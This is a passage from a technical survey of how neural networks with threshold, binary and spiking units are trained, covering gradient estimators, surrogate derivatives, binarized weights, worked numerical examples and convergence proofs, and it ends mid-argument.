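where the primes mark the second run. In the example with losses of 10 and 11, this is 0 when the two outputs agree and −0.5 when they differ. Its standard deviation is 0.25, compared with 3.7 for the average of two runs without a baseline.

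A more elaborate method subtracts a random quantity that is correlated with the estimate and adds back its mean. If the correlation is ρ, scaling the subtracted quantity optimally multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², so a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance. The REBAR estimator does this by running the network on softened versions of the random outputs, which closely resemble the real ones (Wang and Bui, 2026, *Beyond ReinMax*).

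Other estimators accept some bias in exchange for less variance. If the loss ℓ(y) is also defined for y between 0 and 1, we can approximate ℓ₁ − ℓ₀ using the derivative ℓ′. The straight-through estimator uses ℓ′ at the unit's sampled output. Williams had already warned that this need not give the right gradient. For example, if ℓ(y) = y² − y, both outputs give a loss of 0, so the true gradient is zero. But the derivative is −1 at y = 0 and 1 at y = 1, so its average is 2p − 1.

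ReinMax, an estimator from 2023, instead approximates ℓ₁ − ℓ₀ by the average of the two derivatives, which is exact for any quadratic loss and gives 0 in this example. But one run gives only one of the derivatives, so ReinMax has to give rare outputs extra weight, which raises the variance. In a small network that compresses data into discrete codes, Wang and Bui measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the straight-through estimator. Their two modified versions of ReinMax have lower variance but more bias, and trained such networks better than the original.

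Shekhovtsov and colleagues designed their path sample-analytic estimator for networks with many layers. It runs the network once, then calculates how much flipping each unit's output would change the probability that each unit in the next layer outputs 1. It multiplies these changes layer by layer, from the output backwards, to estimate the gradient. This is backpropagation with finite differences in place of slopes, and it takes a similar amount of computation to ordinary backpropagation.

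The calculation approximates the effect of a flip on the next layer as the sum of its effects on the individual units there. This works best when a layer has many units that each matter little. The last hidden layer needs no approximation, so the estimate is unbiased there.

One test used a network with three layers of five units, small enough to compute the exact gradient. Early in training, one sample of this estimator was about as accurate as 1,000 samples of ARM, an advanced unbiased method. Later, when the units' outputs become nearly certain, the approximation gets worse and the unbiased methods improve.

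Shekhovtsov and colleagues also trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10. Their estimator trained it stably with a learning rate of 0.011. REINFORCE diverged unless its learning rate was about 0.0003, and at that rate it made no visible progress.

### Reducing the noise during training

A network trained with noise may behave differently once the noise is gone, so reducing the noise gradually seems sensible. Spallanzani and colleagues call their version of this additive noise annealing and apply it to quantised networks, whose weights and signals take only a few values. Adding noise to a step's input and averaging the output gives a smooth or piecewise smooth curve. Uniform noise gives a straight ramp, and logistic noise gives a sigmoid.

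They prove that the averaged network approaches the quantised one if the noise disappears faster in layers closer to the input. The order matters when a later unit's pre-activation is exactly zero, which is common in quantised networks. The error left over from earlier layers can then determine the unit's output, unless it is small compared with the noise remaining in the later layer. Removing the noise from a later layer first would also stop training early, because that layer's slopes would be zero and no gradient could reach the layers before it.

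They tested this on CIFAR-10 with an eight-layer network in which almost all weights and signals had three possible values. The shape of the noise had little effect on accuracy, but the schedule for removing it had a large effect. Accuracy was worst when the earlier layers were the last to start losing their noise. It reached at most about 79% if the network passed averaged outputs forward during training. It was close to 86% when the forward pass used ordinary quantised outputs and the layers lost their noise one after another, starting from the input.

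However, a network with constant noise also reached about 86%. It too used quantised outputs in the forward pass and noise only to calculate slopes. Annealing therefore did not improve accuracy here, but it could save computation, because backpropagation can stop at the first layer whose noise has disappeared.

### Units made from single electrons and photons

In some hardware, the noise comes from the physics of the device itself. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks*, Dou, Kumara and colleagues (2026) propose a unit in which an electron either occupies a tiny piece of semiconductor or does not. The probability that it does is σ(E/kT), where E is an energy that the pre-activation controls, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The steepness β is therefore proportional to 1/T, so cooling the device makes the unit more like an ideal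 threshold unit. In their optical designs, the output depends either on whether a detector registers light or on whether a single photon transfers its energy to another part of the device.

If we know the probability p that a unit outputs 1, we can use the slope p(1 − p) in backpropagation. When a device gives only the units' outputs, Dou and colleagues read each unit K times and use h(1 − h) instead, where h is the fraction of readings that are 1. On average, this estimate equals (1 − 1/K)p(1 − p), which is half the true slope for two readings and 90% of it for ten. With a single reading, the estimate is always 0.

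The simulated networks had 400 hidden units and classified handwritten digits. With h(1 − h) in the hidden layer, they exceeded 97% test accuracy with at most ten readings per unit, and one variant reached about 98%. With the identity surrogate in the hidden layer, accuracy levelled off at about 93%. All training was in software, so these figures do not show how well real devices would learn.

### Averaging over the inputs

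Averaging over inputs can also produce a smooth loss, even if the unit has no noise. Let each coordinate of the input x follow a standard normal distribution, and let the correct answers be H(u·x) for some vector u of length 1. A step unit with weights w and no bias is trained to reproduce them, and θ is the angle between w and u.

Only the part of x in the plane of w and u affects the two answers, and its direction is equally likely to be any angle in that plane. The answers differ when x falls between the two boundary lines w·x = 0 and u·x = 0, on either side of the origin. This region consists of two opposite wedges of angle θ, which cover 2θ of the full 2π. The probability of an error is therefore

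L(w) = θ/π.

Changing the length of w does not change L. Moving the tip of w a small distance s at right angles to w, directly away from u, increases θ by s/|w|. The gradient of L is therefore perpendicular to w, points away from u, and has length 1/(π|w|).

For example, if |w| = 1 and θ = 60°, the error rate is 1/3 and its gradient has length 0.318. An update with learning rate 0.5 turns w by 9° towards u and reduces the error rate to 0.283. But the loss on any single input, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, has zero gradient at almost every w. Yin and colleagues also assume Gaussian inputs in their theorems about surrogate gradients and the population loss.

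### The gradient as an integral over the boundary

To see where this gradient comes from, let q(x) be any smooth density of inputs, and let ℓ₁(x) and ℓ₀(x) be the losses for input x when the unit outputs 1 and 0. The population loss is

L(w) = ∫ ℓ₀(x) q(x) dx + ∫_{w·x > 0} (ℓ₁(x) − ℓ₀(x)) q(x) dx.

The weights affect only the region of the second integral. If w changes to w + hv for a small number h, the boundary near a point x moves by a distance of about h(v·x)/|w|. The region gains a thin layer of this thickness where v·x is positive and loses one where it is negative. Adding up the contributions of this layer and dividing by h gives the slope in the direction v, and therefore

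∇L = (1/|w|) ∫_{w·x = 0} (ℓ₁(x) − ℓ₀(x)) x q(x) dS,

where dS measures length on a boundary line, or area on a boundary plane. In terms of the delta function, this is the integral of (ℓ₁ − ℓ₀) x δ(w·x) q(x) over all inputs.

In the Gaussian example in the plane, let t be the position of a point along the boundary line, with t = 0 at the origin. On one half of the line the right answer is 0, so ℓ₁ − ℓ₀ = 1. On the other half it is −1. The vector x also reverses direction at the origin, so both halves push the gradient the same way. Its length is

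(1/|w|) · (1/2π) ∫ |t| e^(−t²/2) dt = 1/(π|w|),

which agrees with the slope of θ/π.

Inputs off the boundary contribute nothing, so the entire gradient comes from the boundary, which has zero volume. A finite random sample almost never includes a point on the boundary, so backpropagation on samples returns zero.

The formula also applies to a unit in the first hidden layer of a larger network, if ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the losses with that unit's output set to 1 and to 0. The two losses are equal wherever changing the unit's output leaves the network's output the same. In the network that recognises a triangle, for example, only the triangle's edges therefore contribute.

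### A staircase that approaches a slope

With a finite training set, the error rate is a step function of the weights. Suppose we draw N inputs in the plane and turn w through 180°, starting from the direction of u. The unit's answer to each input changes from right to wrong exactly once, at an angle that is equally likely to be anywhere in the half-turn. The empirical error rate therefore rises from 0 to 1 in N jumps of height 1/N.

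| Number of inputs | Height of a jump | Average gap between jumps | Standard deviation of the error rate at 60° | Slope between jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 18° | 0.149 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.8° | 0.047 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.018° | 0.0047 | 0 |

As N grows, the staircase approaches the straight line θ/π, but its slope between jumps is zero for every N. Larger batches therefore do not give backpropagation a nonzero gradient.

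We can still measure the slope with larger changes in w. With 10,000 inputs, turning w from 60° to 69° adds about 500 errors, give or take 22, which gives the slope to within about 4%. Turning w by only 0.018° adds one error on average, and more than a third of the time it adds none.

We can also estimate the gradient by replacing the boundary with a narrow band around it. If |w| = 1, about 800 of the 10,000 inputs have a pre-activation between −0.1 and 0.1. We add up (ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)x for these inputs and divide by 10,000 times the width of the band, 0.2. At 60°, the sideways part of the result averages very close to the true value, 0.318, with a standard deviation of about 0.014. A wider band reduces the random error by including more inputs, but some of them are farther from the boundary, where ℓ₁ − ℓ₀ may be different. A network with many hidden units also needs much more computation, because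 finding ℓ₁ − ℓ₀ for each unit requires another run of the layers after it.

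## Surrogate gradients in practice, 2012 to 2026

The estimators described so far need extra runs of the network, or are quite noisy or biased. The usual way to train a threshold network is simpler. The forward pass uses the ordinary step functions, and backpropagation replaces H′(z) with a nonzero function s(z), the surrogate derivative. The resulting vector is called a surrogate gradient. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass, as in any other network.

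The perceptron rule already did this for a single unit, with s(z) = 1. According to *AdaSTE* (Le, Høier and colleagues), Saad and Marom trained networks with binary weights in 1990 by replacing the sign function's derivative with that of a smooth function. Geoffrey Hinton presented the method in an online lecture course in 2012 and credited it to Alex Krizhevsky. Bengio, Léonard and Courville tested it and named it the straight-through estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013).

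*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that that name now has two meanings. Some researchers use it for the identity surrogate, and others use it for the estimator for units with random outputs.

### The algorithm

One update of a network with threshold units and real-valued weights has four steps:

1. Run the network forward with real steps, and store every pre-activation z and every output H(z).
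2. Compute the loss and its slope in the network's output, which is f − y for the loss ½(f − y)².
3. Apply the chain rule backwards from the output, using s(z) in place of H′(z) at every threshold unit.
4. Subtract the learning rate times the result from the weights.

For a network with one hidden layer and readout weights aᵢ, step 3 gives hidden unit i the surrogate gradient

(f − y) · aᵢ · s(zᵢ) · x.

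This is the earlier formula for ∂L/∂wᵢ with one factor changed. The readout weights keep their exact gradients. In a deeper network, backpropagation multiplies the signal by another factor of s(z) at each threshold layer.

Programmers can get this behaviour from standard software in one line. Let S be a function whose slope is s, and let "stop" be the instruction that makes the software treat a quantity as a constant. The unit's output is then written as

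H(z) − stop(S(z)) + S(z).

In the forward pass the two copies of S cancel, which leaves H(z). In the backward pass only the last term has a slope, so the software returns s(z). *Switchable Activation Networks* (Ale, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern with the sigmoid as S.

### One weight and five surrogates

In a small example, a threshold unit has one input x = 1, weight w = 0.4, no bias and a readout weight of 2. The target is y = 0, the loss is ½(f − y)² and the learning rate is 0.2. Here z = wx = 0.4, so the unit outputs 1, the network outputs f = 2 and the loss is 2. Any w ≤ 0 would bring the loss to 0, but the true gradient at w = 0.4 is 0, so gradient descent never changes w.

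The loss has slope 2 in the network's output, so it has slope 2 · 2 = 4 in the unit's output. The surrogate gradient in w is 4 · s(0.4) · 1. With the identity surrogate this is 4, and the update moves w to 0.4 − 0.2 · 4 = −0.4. The unit then switches off, which brings the error to zero and stops training.

The sigmoid surrogate is the slope of the sigmoid, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is 0.240 at z = 0.4. The surrogate gradient there is about 0.96, and w moves to 0.208, then 0.010, then −0.190. The output is still wrong after two updates and becomes right after the third.

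The table adds three more surrogates and two more starting points. In the last column the target is 2, so the unit is off at the start and should be on.

| Surrogate | s(z) | Gradient at w = 0.4 | Updates from w = 0.4, target 0 | Updates from w = 1.4, target 0 | Updates from w = −0.4, target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ReLU | 1 if z > 0, otherwise 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | never |
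| Clipped | 1 if −1 ≤ z ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 4 | 1 | never | 1 |
| Sigmoid | σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) | 0.96 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Tanh | 1 − tanh²(z) | 3.42 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The ReLU surrogate uses the slope of max(0, z), which is zero for negative z. At w = −0.4, the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's output is −4, which would push the unit strongly toward switching on, but the surrogate multiplies this slope by 0. The weight can still move if another training input gives the unit a positive z. If z is negative for every training input, a first-layer unit's surrogate gradient is always zero, and the unit stays off permanently.

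The clipped surrogate fails in the same way when z is far from zero on either side. The sigmoid and tanh surrogates never reach exactly zero, so the weight always moves, though slowly when z is far from zero.

### The first experiment

Bengio and colleagues wanted binary units that switch off parts of a network to save computation. Their network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small grey images. It multiplied the output of each of its 2,000 linear hidden units by a gate. A second, smaller path through the network computed the gates, and a penalty kept each gate open for only about 10% of inputs. In principle, the network could then skip 90% of the work in the main path.

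The binary gates were random during training. With the straight-through estimator, the network misclassified 1.39% of the 10,000 MNIST test images. A version with ReLU gates and no noise misclassified 1.60%. Another version, which trained its binary gates with a form of REINFORCE, misclassified 1.89% and needed a learning rate 100 times smaller for the gates. The lead over the ReLU gates is only 21 images, too few to show that binary gates are better, but the experiment does show that the straight-through estimator, though crude, could train them.

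Bengio and colleagues also tried multiplying the signal by the sigmoid's slope, but got better results without the slope. They noted that the estimate can have the wrong sign when the signal passes through more than one hidden layer.

### Binary weights as well as binary outputs

Replacing the weights with +1 and −1 saves more memory and computation than thresholding the units alone, because each weight takes one bit instead of 32 and simple logic operations replace most multiplications. BinaryConnect (2015) binarized the weights, and *Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues, 2016) binarized the hidden units as well.

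A weight that can only be +1 or −1 cannot take a small step. The method therefore stores a real number r for every weight and uses its sign in the network. Each update has five steps:

1. Replace every stored weight r with sign(r).
2. Run the network forward with these binary weights and with sign units.
3. Run backpropagation with the clipped surrogate at the units, which gives a gradient for each binary weight.
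4. Apply that gradient to the stored weight r.
5. If r has left the interval from −1 to 1, move it back to the nearer end.

Suppose that during training a stored weight r starts at 0.032 and each update lowers it by 0.005. The network uses the sign of r, which is +1 through the first six updates and −1 after the seventh. If the program stored only the sign, it would round each of these steps away and the weight would never change. Courbariaux and colleagues add that gradients from single batches of data are noisy, and that the stored weights average out this noise. After training, the device keeps only the signs.

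Step 5 limits stored weights to a magnitude of 1 so that their signs can still change in a reasonable number of updates. A stored weight of 5 has the same effect on the network as one of 0.1, but changing the sign of the larger weight would take about 1,000 updates of 0.005 each. With the limit, changing any weight's sign takes at most about 200 such updates.

The clipped surrogate at the units has a similar purpose. Courbariaux and colleagues found that performance worsened significantly if they let the gradient through when z was large. They also used batch normalization, which rescales each unit's pre-activations over a batch of inputs to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before applying a learned scale and shift. If the rescaled values follow a normal distribution, about 68% of them lie between −1 and 1, where the clipped surrogate lets the gradient through.

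Binarized networks had error rates close to those of ordinary networks on small images. On MNIST, a network with three hidden layers of 4,096 binary units misclassified 0.96% of the test images, compared with 0.94% for the best ordinary network in the comparison. On CIFAR-10, two binarized networks had error rates of 10.15% and 11.40%, while the rates of three ordinary networks ranged from 7.62% to 11.68%. A program written for binary arithmetic ran the MNIST network seven times faster on a graphics processor than an unoptimized program did.

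These figures are now mainly of historical interest. *A Review of Recent Advances of Binary Neural Networks for Edge Computing* (2020) reports that both BinaryConnect and the fully binarized networks did poorly on larger datasets. Later work has concentrated on improving results on those datasets.

### Spiking networks

The units of a spiking network are threshold units with a memory. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, write the standard model in discrete time steps. A unit has a potential U, which leaks away by a constant factor d at each step, grows with the input current I and falls by 1 after a spike:

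U[n+1] = d · U[n] + I[n] − S[n],  S[n] = H(U[n] − 1).

Suppose d = 0.9, the current is always 0.3 and U starts at 0. The potential rises to 0.3, 0.57, 0.813 and then 1.032. This is above 1, so the unit spikes, and the potential drops to 0.229 at the next step.

The current comes from the weighted spikes of other units, and it also decays gradually. The system is therefore a recurrent network, whose state at each step depends on its state at the step before. Backpropagation handles such a network by treating each time step as another layer with the same weights. The derivative of the spike with respect to the potential is again H′, so the exact gradient vanishes in space and in time. Replacing H′ with s(U − 1) makes backpropagation work.

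Sander Bohte was one of the first to do this, in 2011, a year before Hinton's lecture. He used a surrogate derivative made of straight-line pieces. SuperSpike, which Friedemann Zenke and Surya Ganguli published in 2018, used the slope of a "fast sigmoid", z/(1 + |z|). That slope, 1/(1 + |z|)², takes little computation and falls off slowly.

SuperSpike can also adjust the weights while the network runs, whereas ordinary backpropagation through time has to store the state of every unit at every step until the run is over. For each weight, SuperSpike keeps a running record of how that weight has affected the potential so far, and multiplies this record by the surrogate derivative and the current error. To make this possible, it leaves out the effect of a weight on the reset after a spike. Neftci and colleagues report that this omission improved the results. The omission is also a departure from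 the chain rule, in addition to the surrogate derivative.

By 2019 researchers had trained spiking networks with straight-line, exponential and fast-sigmoid surrogates. One group's networks, trained with a straight-line surrogate, performed as well as LSTMs, a standard type of recurrent network. From this variety, Neftci and colleagues concluded that the details of the surrogate are not crucial, but they noted that nobody had yet compared the shapes systematically.

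### Scale and shape

Friedemann Zenke and Tim Vogels compared surrogate derivatives in *The Remarkable Robustness of Surrogate Gradient Learning* (2021), using simulated spiking networks on several classification tasks. Changing the derivative's shape made little difference to performance, but changing its scale could have a substantial effect.

The chain rule suggests why a surrogate's scale matters more than its shape. A backward signal that passes through ten threshold layers is multiplied by ten factors of s(z). The sigmoid surrogate never exceeds ¼, so the product of these factors is at most (¼)¹⁰, or about one millionth. A surrogate with a peak of 2 can multiply the signal by as much as 1,024. In a recurrent network, the factors also accumulate over time steps. Changing a surrogate's shape while keeping its peak fixed affects the signal much less.

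Friesen and Domingos (2017), in *Deep Learning as a Mixed Convex-Combinatorial Optimization Problem*, give this as the most likely reason Bengio and colleagues did better without the sigmoid's slope. But the network in that experiment had only one layer of binary units, so the slope entered each gradient once. For a gate that is open 10% of the time, the slope is 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09, which cuts the signal to about a tenth. Ten such factors in a row would shrink it far more, and a higher learning rate for the gates might have made up for just one.

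If only the weights are binary and the units are ordinary ReLUs, the surrogate also enters each weight's gradient just once, because the backward signal travels through the ReLUs. The surrogate's scale then acts like a learning rate. A bachelor's thesis by Kiemes (2026), *Training Strategies for Binary/Ternary Neural Networks*, tested this case by training a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 with eleven surrogates, five times each. Average accuracy ranged from 89.95% to 90.35% with binary weights, compared with 91.61% with real-valued weights. The sigmoid surrogate reached 90.15% and the identity 90.14%, although the sigmoid's derivative is at most a quarter of the identity's. No surrogate's accuracy differed from the identity's by a statistically significant amount.

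Other choices mattered more. Removing batch normalization lowered accuracy by up to 8.66 percentage points, while the best limit on the stored weights raised it by half a point or less. The experiment gives no reason to expect the choice of surrogate to matter as little in a deep network of threshold units, where the surrogate derivatives multiply across layers.

### Targets for hidden units

The early Madaline rules picked a target output for each hidden unit and then trained the unit towards it. Friesen and Domingos returned to this idea, called target propagation. If every hidden unit has a target for every training input, each unit can be trained separately by the perceptron rule or a similar method. The hard part is finding targets that the units can reach and that also lead to the right output. Friesen and Domingos treat this as a search over combinations of +1 and −1.

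A full search takes exponential time, so their practical algorithm uses a shortcut. Let g be the slope of the next layer's loss in a unit's output. The target t is +1 if g is negative and −1 if g is positive. The unit then takes one small gradient step on a loss of its own, which depends on t and z and which the algorithm multiplies by |g|. Different choices of this loss give familiar results:

| Loss of the unit | Its slope in z, times the weight \|g\| | Equivalent surrogate |
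|---|---|---|
| −tz | g | Identity |
| 1 − tz, held constant beyond z = ±1 | g if −1 < z < 1, otherwise 0 | Clipped |
| 1 − tanh(tz) | g · (1 − tanh²(z)) | Tanh |

Friesen and Domingos prove the equivalence for the clipped surrogate and present it as a justification for the straight-through estimator. The equivalence explains what a surrogate derivative does to a single unit, but not whether the target it trains the unit towards is a good one. The shape of s(z) determines how strongly training adjusts units far from their threshold.

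They acknowledge this weakness. If the next layer's loss is convex and g points towards the unit's present output, flipping that unit alone cannot help. If g points towards the opposite output, flipping may or may not help. With a target of 0.8 in the worked example, the unit's possible outputs of 0 and 2 have losses of 0.32 and 0.72, so it should stay off. When it is off, however, the slope is (0 − 0.8) · 2 = −1.6, which pushes it to switch on. With the identity surrogate, a learning rate of 0.2 and a start at w = −0.1, the weight goes through −0.1, 0.22, −0.26, 0.06 and −0.42 before returning to −0.1. The unit is on for two steps out of five, so its output averages the target of 0.8 but never equals it.

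The experiments compared the third loss in the table, the "soft hinge", with the clipped surrogate. The soft hinge amounts to the tanh surrogate, so they in effect compared two shapes with the same peak. All weights were real-valued. The larger tests used two well-known image networks and ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Network and dataset | Clipped surrogate | Soft hinge | Ordinary ReLU units |
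|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, CIFAR-10 | 80.6% | 81.3% | 86.5% |
| 8 layers, CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.2% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 46.7% | 47.3% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 49.1% | 47.8% | 69.1% |

The soft hinge was slightly better in three cases and worse in the fourth, ResNet-18. Friesen and Domingos attributed the worse result to settings that earlier researchers had tuned for the clipped surrogate, but they ran that test only once. When units could take several values instead of two, the soft hinge did much better, reaching 64.3% on ResNet-18 against 60.6% for the clipped surrogate. For sign units, the choice of surrogate changed accuracy by about a point, while networks trained with either surrogate were 14 to 21 points behind ReLU networks on ImageNet.

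### Updating only the weights that should flip

Le and colleagues (2022) introduced AdaSTE, which changes how stored weights are updated in networks with binary weights and real-valued units. If r is the stored weight and g is the gradient with respect to its sign, AdaSTE updates r only when r and g have the same sign. For example, if r = 0.3 and g = 2, gradient descent lowers r and moves it closer to changing sign, so AdaSTE makes the update. If g is −2 instead, gradient descent would raise r, which would leave the binary weight at +1 and only make it harder to change later, so AdaSTE skips the update.

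Like the perceptron rule, AdaSTE leaves a weight unchanged if it already has the sign that gradient descent would push it toward. Otherwise, it uses the plain gradient g when the stored weight r is at most 2 in magnitude, and g multiplied by 2/|r| beyond that.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, AdaSTE averaged 94.1% accuracy over five runs, compared with 91.9% for BinaryConnect and 94.8% for real-valued weights. The gap between AdaSTE and BinaryConnect was larger on CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, where AdaSTE reached 69.3%, the best rival method 65.9%, and BinaryConnect 54.6%. BinaryConnect's runs varied widely there, and another group had measured 59.1% for it. The AdaSTE figures come from training that starts with softer weights and gradually hardens them, but using binary weights from the start lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Le and colleagues expected that extending the method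 to binary units would be harder to justify and to train.

### A second path for the gradient

*SURGE* (2026) tries to improve the surrogate gradient of fully binarized networks by learning part of it. During training, every binary layer B has a companion layer A of the same size with real-valued weights. The output of the pair is

B(x) − stop(λA(x)) + λA(x).

This is the same technique used to implement a surrogate in ordinary software. The two copies of A cancel in the forward pass, so the network computes the same output as it would without them. In the backward pass, the gradient flows through B using the clipped surrogate and also through A, which has no threshold to block it. The companion layers can be removed after training.

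The number λ keeps the second gradient small. SURGE sets λ at each step so that the length of the signal from A is a fixed fraction of the length of the signal from B, and 1% worked best in its tests. When λ was constant and too large, accuracy fell by as much as 17.7 points.

On ImageNet, a binarized ResNet-18 reached 62.0% when trained in one stage. The comparison in *SURGE* shows how far the field has come since 2016:

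| Method | Accuracy of ResNet-18 on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| The 2016 binarized network | 42.2% |
| XNOR-Net (2016) | 51.2% |
| Bi-Real Net (2018) | 56.4% |
| ReCU (2021) | 61.0% |
| RBONN (2022) | 61.4% |
| SURGE (2026) | 62.0% |
| Real-valued weights and units | 69.6% |

Most of the 20-point rise came before SURGE, and much of it came from changes to the forward pass, such as scaling factors for the binary weights and extra connections that carry real-valued signals around the binary layers. With a longer, two-stage training procedure, SURGE reached 66.7% and RBONN 66.5%. On GLUE, a set of language tasks, the language model BERT averaged 83.9 without binarization. When binarized, it averaged 72.0 with SURGE and 70.6 with the best earlier method.

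Tests with a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 measured the effect of each part of the method. Accuracy was 87.4% without the companion layers. It rose to 87.7% when they supplied gradients only where the clipped surrogate is zero, to 87.6% when they supplied them only where it is 1, and to 88.0% when they supplied them everywhere. Restoring the clipped signals therefore accounts for only part of the benefit. These gains are small, and the standard deviation between repeats was as high as 0.32 points in Kiemes's runs of a 20-layer network with binary weights.

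*SURGE* describes the gradient through A as less biased and proves a formula for the best λ. The proof assumes an ideal gradient that nobody can observe. The formula gives a positive λ only if the signal from A points, on average, towards what the surrogate gradient is missing, and the construction does not guarantee this. The weights of A do not affect the network's output, so their true gradient is zero and they too learn from a substitute gradient.

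### Where the method is used now

Surrogate gradients are a standard way to train spiking networks, whose main attraction is low energy use. *Modern Neuromorphic AI* (Simeone, 2026) collects measurements from Loihi, an Intel chip for spiking networks. Compared with conventional networks of similar accuracy on graphics processors, Loihi was about 109 times as energy-efficient at recognising spoken keywords and 100 times at classifying CIFAR-10 images, but only twice as efficient at dividing images into regions. One spiking language model has an estimated 32-fold energy advantage, but that figure comes from counting operations, not from measuring a chip.

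Neuroscientists also use surrogate gradients to train models of the brain. *Temporal Conditioning Spiking Latent Variable Models of the Neural Response* (2023) fits spiking networks to the activity of real neurons as they respond to natural scenes.

Ale and colleagues use surrogate gradients for their original 2013 purpose, switching off units that an input does not need. Each unit in their network has a gate that is either open or closed, trained with the sigmoid surrogate. Units whose gates stay closed can be removed after training, leaving a smaller network.

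Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, tested whether networks generalise better when their hidden layers discard information about the input. They chose threshold units because the outputs are easy to count. A layer of ten threshold units carries at most 10 bits of information about the input, whereas in a network with continuous outputs that information can be infinite. They trained 375 networks with the clipped surrogate and real-valued weights. Many of the networks discarded information during training, but those that discarded more did not consistently generalise better.

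The method has also spread to discrete choices that involve no threshold units. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) applies it to simulations in which one randomly chosen reaction happens at a time. The forward pass carries out exactly one reaction, and the backward pass computes gradients as if a weighted mixture of all the possible reactions had occurred. A temperature setting controls how even the mixture is. A high temperature gives smoother gradients, but the mixture then resembles the real simulation less closely.

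## Proofs that surrogate gradients lower the loss, and where they fail, since 2019

The perceptron theorem covers one threshold unit on separable data. For networks with hidden threshold units, surrogate gradients had almost no theory until 2019, when Yin and colleagues proved that two surrogates lower the population loss of a small network and that the identity surrogate can raise it. The population loss has a nonzero gradient, so they could compare the average surrogate gradient with the true one.

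### The population loss in closed form

The input consists of m patches x₁, …, xₘ, such as small pieces of an image, and each patch is a list of n numbers. Every patch has its own threshold unit, but all m units share the same weights w and have no bias. The network outputs

f = a₁H(w·x₁) + … + aₘH(w·xₘ),

and training adjusts both w and the readout weights a. The targets come from a "teacher", a network of the same form with weights u of length 1 and readout weights a*. A perfect solution therefore exists. All the numbers in the input are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, and the loss is ½(f − y)².

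To find the population loss L, we only need the probability that two units are both on. Units on different patches are independent, so this probability is ¼. On the same patch, a unit with weights w and one with weights u are both on with probability ½ − θ/(2π), where θ is the angle between w and u. Multiplying out the square and collecting terms gives

L = ⅛ [ |a − a*|² + (S − S*)² + (4θ/π) a·a* ],

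where S and S* are the sums of the entries of a and a*. Yin and colleagues write the same formula with matrices.

With one patch and a = a* = 1, the first two terms vanish and L = θ/(2π). This agrees with the earlier result that a single unit makes an error with probability θ/π, since each error here has a loss of ½.

Backpropagation gives the correct gradient in a without a surrogate. L depends on w only through θ, so its gradient in w is perpendicular to w, with length |a·a*|/(2π|w|). Gradient descent on L turns w towards u if a·a* is positive and away from u if a·a* is negative.

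This can trap training in a poor local minimum. Suppose m = 2 and a* = (1, 0), so the target is the teacher's output for the first patch. If w = −u, each unit is on exactly when the teacher's unit is off. The best readout for these units is a = (−⅓, ⅔), which has a loss of 1/6. Because a·a* = −⅓ is negative, turning w towards u raises the loss, even though the loss is 0 at w = u and a = a*. A trainable constant in the readout would remove this trap, because 1 minus the first unit's output equals the target. In general, the model has such a local minimum when S*² is less than (m + 1)|a*|²/2.

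### Why the ReLU surrogate goes downhill

Take one patch again, with a = a* = 1. The surrogate gradient for one input is

(H(w·x) − H(u·x)) · s(w·x) · x.

Let ŵ be w divided by its length. The average of H(w·x)x over Gaussian inputs is ŵ/√(2π), so the average surrogate gradient with the identity surrogate is (ŵ − u)/√(2π). The ReLU surrogate's derivative is zero when the unit is off. By symmetry, those inputs contribute half of the identity surrogate's average gradient, so the ReLU surrogate gives the other half, (ŵ − u)/(2√(2π)).

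The angle between the vector ŵ − u and the true gradient is θ/2, so at θ = 60° the surrogate gradient is 30° off. The surrogate gradient is less than 90° off unless w points exactly away from u, so a small enough step lowers the loss.

For m patches, the average surrogate gradients in w are

ReLU: [ (|a|² + S(S − S*)) ŵ − (a·a*) u ] / (2√(2π))

identity: [ |a|² ŵ − (a·a*) u ] / √(2π).

The true gradient is perpendicular to ŵ, so only the term in u affects the inner product with it. For the ReLU surrogate this inner product is

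(a·a*)² sin θ / (2(2π)^(3/2) |w|),

and for the identity surrogate it is twice as large. Neither is ever negative.

This is not enough to prove that training works, because the surrogate gradient in w, call it g, also has a component along w. To first order, an update with learning rate ε lowers the loss by ε times the sum of the squared length of the gradient in a and the inner product of g with the true gradient in w. The curvature of the loss can offset this decrease by an amount proportional to ε²|g|², plus a similar term for a. Near a minimum the first-order decrease shrinks towards zero, so |g|² must shrink with it, or the curvature term can exceed the decrease.

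Yin and colleagues prove that, with the ReLU surrogate, |g|² is at most a constant times that sum, as long as a stays bounded and w does not become too short. With a small enough learning rate, every update then lowers the loss, and the weights converge to a saddle point or a local minimum. That minimum may be the spurious one, so the loss may not reach zero.

The same result holds for the clipped-ReLU surrogate, which is 1 for z between 0 and 1 and 0 elsewhere. The clipped surrogate for sign units, by contrast, is 1 on both sides of zero. The Gaussian assumption can also be weakened to any distribution of patches that looks the same in every direction.

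### Where the identity surrogate fails

At the spurious minimum in the example, u = −ŵ, |a|² = 5/9, S = ⅓ and S* = 1. The ReLU formula gives 5/9 − 2/9 − 3/9 = 0, so training can stop there. The identity formula omits the term S(S − S*) = −2/9, so its surrogate gradient has length (2/9)/√(2π), or about 0.089.

This vector points along w, so each update shortens w without turning it. If w has length 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, w passes through zero after 113 updates and then points towards u. The readout has not changed, because its gradient is zero at the minimum, so it still fits w's old direction. The loss jumps from 1/6 to 1/3.

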